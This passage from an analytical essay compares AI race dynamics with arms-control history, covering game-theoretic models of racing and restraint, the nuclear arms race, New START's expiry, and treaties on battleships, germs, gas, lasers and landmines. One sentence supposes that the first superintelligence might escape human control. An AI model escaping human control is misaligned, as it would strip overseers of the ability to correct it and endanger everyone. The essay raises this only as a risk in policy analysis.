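It is hard to say which description fits the United States and China better. If Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, China may be close enough to gamble. But it would also have to be racing for a decisive advantage, and the public evidence for that is weak. Even if China were, Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that other countries should help the laggard catch up. They think reducing enmity may work better, since enmity never makes a race safer in their model.

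### A sprint near the end

States that are holding back today might change their minds if advanced AI suddenly looked close. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that this could happen once researchers have solved the main theoretical problems and divided the remaining work into separate engineering tasks. Before then, extra money makes little difference. In 1932, no amount of spending would have produced an atomic bomb within three years, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Once the work is divided, a government could hire thousands of people to do different parts at once. Levin and Maas call this period the runway.

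In Levin and Maas's account, a government regularly asks itself whether it could sprint to AGI if it spent enough. While the answer is no, it loses little by supporting international cooperation. Once the answer becomes yes, it also realises that its rival could sprint, and it may start first even if it isn't sure that the science is ready. Levin and Maas call this a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, a long period of cooperation would be poor evidence that cooperation will last.

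Levin and Maas were wrong about who could afford a sprint. They thought that spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme was effectively beyond private companies. Each of those projects took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive years, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. Four American companies together planned about nine times that much capital expenditure for 2026. Levin and Maas also listed sudden increases in funding and more nationalistic AI policies as signs that the runway had come into view, and both have since appeared. But neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly begun a crash programme, so the sudden change they expected from governments has not clearly happened.

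Levin and Maas's argument also has a gap, because being close to advanced AI brings the danger closer as well as the prize. In the worked example, a state that puts p at 8% would sprint only if it expected its rival to sprint, however close advanced AI is. Levin and Maas are right that the incentives could change suddenly, but the result could be an assurance game, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

The 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues gives some support to both sides. States are more likely to race when they are sure they can build superintelligence, and some doubt about this widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. A pause also becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, which could happen if the loser shared in the benefits. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are level, unlike in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

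*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the choice of when to deploy AGI. In the model, research time improves safety, quickly at first and then more slowly, and deploying without any testing makes misalignment (the system not doing what its makers intended) almost certain. But each player that waits risks letting the other deploy first. The subtitle refers to a "suicide region", in which players race although they expect a net loss. Both states in the worked example are in this position when they race with p at 8% and q at 12%.

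*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which every country cuts its safety work to the minimum. But the paper measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. This measure leaves out the risk of catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment is a future one. A government that dismisses the risk of catastrophe may reason this way, but the prisoner's dilemma follows from leaving that risk out.

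### How much risk growth would justify

A society might accept some risk of extinction even without a rival, because advanced AI could make it much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk a single planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally would accept.

In his simple model, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, a figure he admits he made up. Using the AI makes sense until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio eventually reaches ten.

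How long the planner runs the AI depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are rich or poor. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive, and accepts about a one in three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, and accepts a 4% risk. At 3, the planner accepts a risk of about 2%.

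The answer is just as sensitive to the level of risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts, even at a risk aversion of 1. Two experts who put the annual risk at 1% and 2% could therefore disagree about whether to use the technology for decades or not at all.

Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that his planner would accept, if the alternative were ordinary growth of 2% a year:

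| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because consumption can add only so much to welfare. Longer lives justify far more risk. A cure for cancer reduces the chance of dying, so a planner can weigh it directly against the chance that AI kills everyone. But Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it would also prevent everything that later generations might do, and they would accept less risk.

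If AI does not lengthen lives, the planner would accept a double-digit risk only with fairly low risk aversion. A government with ordinary risk aversion that accepts such a risk probably fears a rival, doubts the danger or expects large gains in health. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so Jones's reasoning implies that a poorer country might accept a gamble that a richer one would refuse, even if both agreed on the odds.

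### What the models leave out

These models treat each state as a single person with one set of beliefs, but the people who decide may not suffer the consequences. A president who expects to leave office in two years may get credit for a lead today and leave a later disaster to a successor. In the United States, companies do most of the development, so even if the government decides that holding back is better, it may be unable to slow them down without new laws.

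These models also mostly leave out misperception. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, assume that each state sees exactly how much the other knows. In the worked assurance game, a state races if it puts the chance of its rival racing above 26%. If the rival built a new data centre for hospitals and factories, the state could mistake it for a sign of racing and raise its estimate above 26%. The rival would then have good reason to race too. The American reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation project was partly a mistake of this kind.

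Repeated play could make restraint easier. Suppose the first row of the worked example described one round of a contest that might continue. A state that raced alone would gain 4.8 in that round, but if its rival then raced in every later round, it would lose 8 in each of them. Holding would be rational as long as the chance of another round was at least 37.5%. This argument applies to a contest with many small steps, such as successive models, but not to a race decided by a single victory. Tomasik notes that scholars have sometimes modelled arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas with imperfect information, in which a false alarm can set off retaliation.

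Side payments could change the game too. If each state in the first row promised to pay the other 5 for holding, the payments would cancel out when both held. Racing alone would be worth 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual holding, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. With a promise of 7, holding would be better whatever the rival did. These promises would be hard to enforce, since nobody could make a state that had just won a decisive advantage pay its debts.

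Sharing benefits in advance would avoid some of this difficulty. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Both countries benefit from keeping to the deal, so no outside authority has to enforce it. But when the rewards of leading are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

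## What the nuclear arms race shows

The nuclear arms race, the best-documented one on record, began with the kind of misperception that most models of a race leave out.

### Racing against a German bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in late 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would be the first to turn the discovery into a weapon. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of this danger in 1939, and the American programme that followed became the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also started work on a bomb during the war, though the German and Japanese programmes did not get far.

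In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. A bomb would take several years, and the army needed the workers and materials sooner. The Allies did not know this, so for more than two years they kept racing to build a bomb before Germany did. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one.

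The project went on anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined to deter Hitler, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren wrote in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the colleagues who shared his worries most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no scruples to overcome. Security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example could not persuade others.

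The Manhattan Project is a strong example of de Garis's point that a project can outlive its purpose. The war with Japan gave it a new purpose, but Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies.

The mistaken race against Germany then helped start a real one with the Soviet Union. Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. His spies had already taken a great deal of information from Los Alamos. Days after the bombing, the American government published a technical account of its project, and the Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies. Without the fear of Germany, somebody would probably still have built a bomb, but perhaps years later and in peacetime, when such an expensive project would have been harder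 to justify.

### Who would disarm first

In early 1946 a group of experts led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, proposed a way to prevent an arms race. A United Nations agency would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The group did not think inspecting national plants would be enough, because the same plant can make material for power stations or weapons. If no country were allowed to own such a plant, finding a national one would prove cheating. The agency would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no country would hold all of them if the agreement collapsed.

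President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the UN, and Baruch made it tougher. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered within days with a plan of his own. They disagreed most seriously about the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up only at the end. Gromyko wanted every country to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect.

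Each side's plan called for the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the Soviet position to a card game. He said the Soviets held two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

Inspection was almost as difficult. Any system thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have let foreigners travel around the Soviet Union, which was secretive and still weak from the war, and Stalin would not allow it. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to avoid punishment, but Gromyko insisted on keeping them. Zaidi and Dafoe think this mattered less than Baruch supposed, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, with or without a vote. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission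 voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

Both governments seem to have preferred having the bomb to a world without it, so a fairer order of steps might not have been enough to rescue the plan. Stalin had fully committed himself to a bomb by then, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last for years. The situation was therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game, in which mutual fear is the only obstacle to cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome, though they had far more evidence about Washington than about Moscow.

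### The hydrogen bomb

Groves wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. Some physicists wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to make.

The government's scientific advisory committee on atomic energy, which Oppenheimer chaired, met that October and unanimously opposed the programme. Six of the eight members present thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to ask other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They argued that a country that broke the pledge would have to test the bomb, and that other countries would probably detect the test. They also thought America's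 existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with.

Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. According to accounts of the final meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and decided within minutes. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

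This time the United States had a real rival, since Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence against holding back alone, but weaker evidence against the pledge, because Truman never proposed one. He could have done so while research continued, and would have lost very little if Stalin had refused.

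### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and then used the same kind of rocket to launch the first satellite. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of these missiles by the early 1960s, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

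The missile gap favoured the United States. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped establish that the Soviet Union had only about four long-range missiles ready to fire. The United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He wanted to look strong, but his bluff helped bring about an American build-up that he could not match.

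The discovery did not stop that build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones, and his successors built enough long-range missiles to catch up. As with the German bomb, the United States had raced against a rival that did not exist, and it later faced a real one.

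Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too, as Groves did with the Soviet atomic bomb. A government that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but the German case and the missile gap are good reasons to spend heavily on finding out what a rival is doing before spending far more to get ahead of it.

### Limits on tests, spread and numbers

Governments made more progress when they attempted less than Baruch had. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They had discussed a complete ban, but Washington wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept, so they banned only the tests they could detect without inspections. Testing moved underground, where about three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place. The treaty prevented a lot of exposure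 to radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, members that had them agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, four of them outside the treaty.

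South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads and sent them to Russia. Sweden, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all abandoned programmes at various stages. AI Impacts lists countries without nuclear weapons among its plausible cases of resisting a tempting technology but has not investigated them. Many of these countries gave up less than it seems. South Korea could rely on American protection, and American threats to withdraw it helped stop the programme. Moscow controlled the launch of the warheads in Ukraine. Russia's later invasion has also made Ukraine's decision a discouraging example for anyone considering a similar step.

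The number of warheads in the world fell 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the cuts came in the 1990s. Treaties set some of the limits, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed, and neither side needed as many weapons once the rivalry had faded. The cuts are therefore better evidence of what happens when military pressure eases than of what treaties can do while it is strong.

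### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits anyway, but Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

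Trump wants any new treaty to include China, which has tripled its arsenal since 2020. China now has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI. Even if China reached 1,000 warheads, its arsenal would be only about a quarter the size of either the American or the Russian stockpile. China has traditionally said that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before it negotiates, which again raises the question of who should go first.

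The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

Nuclear testing is also in dispute. In February an American official accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020 and muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. China called the claim "outright lies", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). The international test-monitoring organisation found no sign of a test on the day in question. But its network reliably detects only explosions equivalent to at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, as Hansler and Atwood (2026)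 report in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*. The alleged tests were in the hundreds of tonnes, so they could have fallen below that limit.

Even so, no country has carried out a full-scale nuclear test since North Korea in 2017, the longest gap since 1945. The treaty banning all tests has never come into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Governments have mostly followed its ban on large explosions anyway, which everyone can detect, but they accuse each other of breaking it with small ones. This restraint may not last, because Trump called in 2025 for the United States to resume testing.

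On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand that the others cut their arsenals first. In October Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that Washington was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites, so access is still under negotiation eighty years after the Baruch Plan.

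### What each view can claim

All of these limits came after the weapon existed. They reduced the number of warheads, slowed their spread and ended most testing, but no agreement prevented the invention of the atomic bomb or the hydrogen bomb.

The nuclear arms race is the best evidence for the inevitability view. Several countries started atomic programmes, and the American one continued after its original purpose was gone. Truman overruled the country's most senior scientific advisers, who unanimously opposed the hydrogen bomb, because the Soviet Union might build it. But this record shows only that someone will build such a weapon. If the pressure had been irresistible for every country that could build one, there would be far more than nine nuclear powers. Also, no one seriously tried to prevent either weapon by agreement. The Baruch Plan came after the atomic bomb had been built, and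 Truman never took up Fermi and Rabi's proposal for an agreement on the hydrogen bomb.

Those who favour racing can point to Stalin, who would almost certainly have built both the atomic and hydrogen bombs whatever the United States did. What happened after America won the race to the atomic bomb is harder for them to explain. America had the only atomic bombs for four years, longer than the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive with superintelligence. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and built its own bomb. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had hoped the bomb would help him in negotiations but found that it did not. Supporters of racing can fairly answer that America had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and that superintelligence would add to its owner's power much faster. America could also have attacked the Soviet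 programme but chose not to. An overwhelming advantage settles a rivalry only if its owner is willing to use it, and many people who want a democracy to win the AI race would be horrified if that democracy used its advantage this way.

Enemies made arms agreements and largely kept them, which is encouraging for the restraint view. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws this lesson from the first American-Soviet arms limits of 1972. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted rules may be far more feasible for AI than one powerful world authority, which fits the record from 1963 onwards.

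Limits set after the invention may not be enough for AI, however. The world survived the first atomic bomb and had time to negotiate about the next 70,000. If the first superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no time to negotiate. The nuclear record is more reassuring about terrorists misusing AI or armies relying on it, because those dangers grow with the number of systems and users. The closest precedent for a ban on superintelligence is Truman's 1950 choice about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which would be much more dangerous than the atomic bombs that already existed.

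### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments paid for the early nuclear programmes and owned the results. If Truman had cancelled the hydrogen bomb, no American company would have built it for profit. Private firms lead the development of AI and would continue if the Pentagon lost interest, so a president can't stop it by cutting a budget. AI is easier to stop in another way, because a company has to obey the law of the country it operates in, whereas nobody could order Stalin to disarm.

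Nuclear weapons also had no commercial market. In 1946 people hoped for cheap atomic electricity, but no industry depended on it yet, so limits on weapons would have cost the economy almost nothing. AI already earns its makers tens of billions of dollars a year, and a rule that slowed it down would face opposition from investors and users as well as generals.

Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce and requires large specialised plants that are fairly easy to notice. Seismometers can also detect a full-scale test from thousands of kilometres away. Data centres are large too, but it is much harder to tell from outside what they are used for. Whether inspectors could tell is a technical question that can't be settled from the history of nuclear weapons.

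Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference, which makes restraint over AI harder. Once a country can be sure of striking back after any attack, more warheads add little. "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth," Trump said of nuclear weapons in November. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so rivals would find it harder to agree on a limit.

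People had seen what a nuclear weapon could do to a city before they negotiated about nuclear weapons. Nobody has seen an AI system do anything comparable, so warnings about AI are easier to call a hoax. But Truman and Stalin never had to worry that their bombs would turn against them, so a government that fears losing control of AI has a reason for restraint that they lacked.

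## What other weapons agreements show

Governments have also agreed to limit battleships, biological weapons, poison gas, blinding lasers and landmines. None of these could destroy a country overnight, so these agreements are a better guide to how restraint works when the stakes are lower.

| Weapon and year of agreement | How useful it was | Whether others could see cheating | What the agreement achieved | How it ended |
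|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Very: the main measure of naval power | Yes, apart from small excesses in weight | About 14 years without a battleship race | Japan left, and it expired in 1936 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Doubtful in battle | Hardly at all | Most countries have none, but the Soviet programme grew | Still in force |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Moderate | Large stocks, usually; small ones, often not | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 | Still in force, despite Syria's attacks |
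| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Uncertain | Probably, once an army used them | No army has openly adopted them | Still in force |
| Landmines that target people, 1997 | High for a country that fears invasion | Mostly | Members gave up or destroyed over 53 million mines | Five countries left in 2025 and 2026; 162 remain |

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, including some still under construction. They scrapped most of them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which France and Italy also signed, Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers. Japan could have three-fifths as much, and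 France and Italy could each have a third as much.

The treaty had no provision for inspectors. A battleship takes years to build, usually in the open, so a spy can detect one by watching the shipyard. A navy could hide some extra weight, and Japan and Italy did build cruisers well over the limit, but this was not enough to change the naval balance.

Competition moved to other kinds of ships. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built them up to the maximum size. Talks on limiting the number failed in 1927 and succeeded only in 1930. Japan and the United States also turned unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed within limits. Two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 had begun as a battle cruiser and a battleship that Japan would otherwise have had to scrap.

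Japan resented its smaller share of battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty. In 1934 it announced that it would leave, which gave its rivals two years' warning before the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The treaty is strong evidence for the restraint view because it limited the most prized weapons of the day for 14 years, but the limits lasted only while Japan was willing to accept a smaller share.

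### Germs and gas

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. These weapons act slowly, depend on the wind and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or storing them. It had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

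The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines. At its peak, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

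Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts to limit weapons since antiquity, rate the convention banning biological weapons "generally successful, with some exceptions". That is reasonable given how few countries have had such weapons, but too generous given the quantity produced, because the largest biological weapons programme in history came after the ban.

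The Soviet Union secretly sped up its germ weapons programme after the United States stopped its own, which is probably the best example for people who favour racing to build AI. The United States lost very little by stopping, because it could still have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A country that secretly built a decisive form of AI would gain far more than the Soviet Union did.

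Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as military depots. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only one other major non-nuclear agreement since 1945 that required verification, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Members of the chemical convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

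Armies had some reason to keep these weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and vision and make them shoot less accurately. But a well-equipped enemy can protect its soldiers with masks and use gas in return.

In August 2013, Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in the suburbs of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It used sarin again in 2017, and international investigators concluded that its air force had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors said there could be more than 100 sites to check, several times as many as Syria had declared. The convention therefore removed most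 of Syria's arsenal, but inspectors could not find what Syria chose to hide. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

### Lasers and landmines

By the early 1990s, several countries could probably have built lasers that permanently blinded enemy soldiers. In 1995, governments banned weapons designed to do this. A Chinese manufacturer was already advertising one, but no army had yet put them into general use, and the ban has held so far.

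The ban on blinding lasers oddly still allows soldiers to kill enemies by other means. Scharre and Lamberth think it has lasted partly because it is so narrow. Armies can still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, which is almost as useful in a fight. The ban is good evidence that countries can agree to prohibit a weapon before they depend on it, but they gave up very little in this case.

Rules from 1980 limited where armies could lay landmines, but many armies ignored them. In 1997, after a campaign by charities and veterans, 122 countries signed a complete ban on mines designed to explode when a person comes near. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The number of people killed or injured by mines each year fell from about 25,000 in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026).

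Then Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty at the end of 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that they were the first countries to leave, and all five cited the threat from Russia. A member of parliament told Polish radio that almost three million mines had significantly delayed the Russian advance, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. That number is doubtful, because a June 2022 report cited by Scharre and Lamberth found no credible information that Ukrainian forces had used such mines. Polish politicians still acted on what they believed about the mines.

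Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty, because a member at war has to wait until the war is over. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that the suspension is also unlawful, and that Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some delivered by drone.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, more than in any year since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain much of this, because they began taking effect only at the end of that year. About half of the victims were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. Casualties in Syria rose as people returned to homes they had fled.

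Poland and Finland gave notice and left the Mine Ban Treaty openly, rather than cheating, because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, but their membership does little to reassure a country that borders Russia.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Arms are expensive, so two rivals could both save money by agreeing to buy fewer. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a government could prove it was not cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere.

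Inspectors, however, also see things they didn't come to check. A man accused of theft can clear his name by letting his neighbours search his house, but they will then learn where he keeps his savings and which window doesn't lock. If he suspects one of them is a burglar, he may refuse the search even though he has stolen nothing.

In the model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The watcher offers concessions for as long as the first state does not arm. If we ignore the fact that future gains count for less than present ones, the first state keeps its promise when

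[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the watcher can offer for compliance, G is the gain from becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheat's expected loss, because the concessions end if the watcher detects the effort or the new weapons appear. The right side is the cheat's expected gain.

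Suppose that a secret effort requires spending 1 and has a 10% chance of success, that success would be worth 120, and that the concessions are worth 20. Cheating then has an expected gain of 11, so the state will comply only if the other state has at least a 50% chance of detecting an effort. If satellites and spies alone provide that chance, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If they provide only a 20% chance, the states need inspectors to make up the difference.

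But inspections thorough enough to give a 50% chance of detection may also show the watcher where to attack. Suppose that above 40%, the watcher would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The first state will then accept at most 40%, while the watcher needs at least 50%, so there is no deal, although both would prefer one. If someone invented a way of inspecting that was safe up to 60%, any chance of detection between 50% and 60% would work.

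It follows that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however much either stood to gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated could arm no faster than it would have without the deal, and the other side would know at once, so the other side would lose nothing by trying a deal.

This suggests that players in an assurance game need more than a way to check on each other. The state under inspection also has to trust the inspectors, and it may have good reason not to.

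### Palaces, factories and shipyards

Iraq provides the most vivid evidence. It had stopped its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept blocking inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the agency that hid his weapons also guarded him. His palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but searching them would also have shown how to reach him. The inspections never satisfied Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

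Saddam's fear convincingly explains his obstruction of inspections, but the suspicion of him was also justified. Iraq had hidden weapons work for years, and much of it was revealed only when his son-in-law defected. Saddam planned to resume the work once sanctions ended, so a deal might not have lasted long even with perfect inspections.

The period between the world wars is a better test, because the same countries tried to limit several weapons at once. They agreed on battleships, which spies could count, but not on armies or aircraft. A factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly to hide how dangerously low its military stocks were. The head of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

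The powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention this option in a footnote but say the economic loss might have been too great. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the same dilemma for almost any technology with both civilian and military uses. Similarly, checking that nobody builds advanced AI may be easier than checking that nobody uses it for war, but a ban would require everyone to give up the civilian benefits.

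The Cold War suggests that arms agreements become easier to reach when countries can detect weapons without exposing other secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made missile silos easy to count. Countries could still hide mobile missiles from satellites. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty instead used a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of a permitted one.

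Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Other things also changed before 1987, notably the Soviet leadership. Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken the country. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can itself make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

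### What makes a ban desirable and feasible

Inspection is only one of the conditions Scharre and Lamberth identify for a successful ban. They first ask whether governments want a ban, which depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Usefulness matters most. They then ask whether a ban could work, which requires that countries know exactly what it forbids, can obey it in practice, and can see whether others are obeying. A ban is also more likely to succeed if it needs fewer countries to take part.

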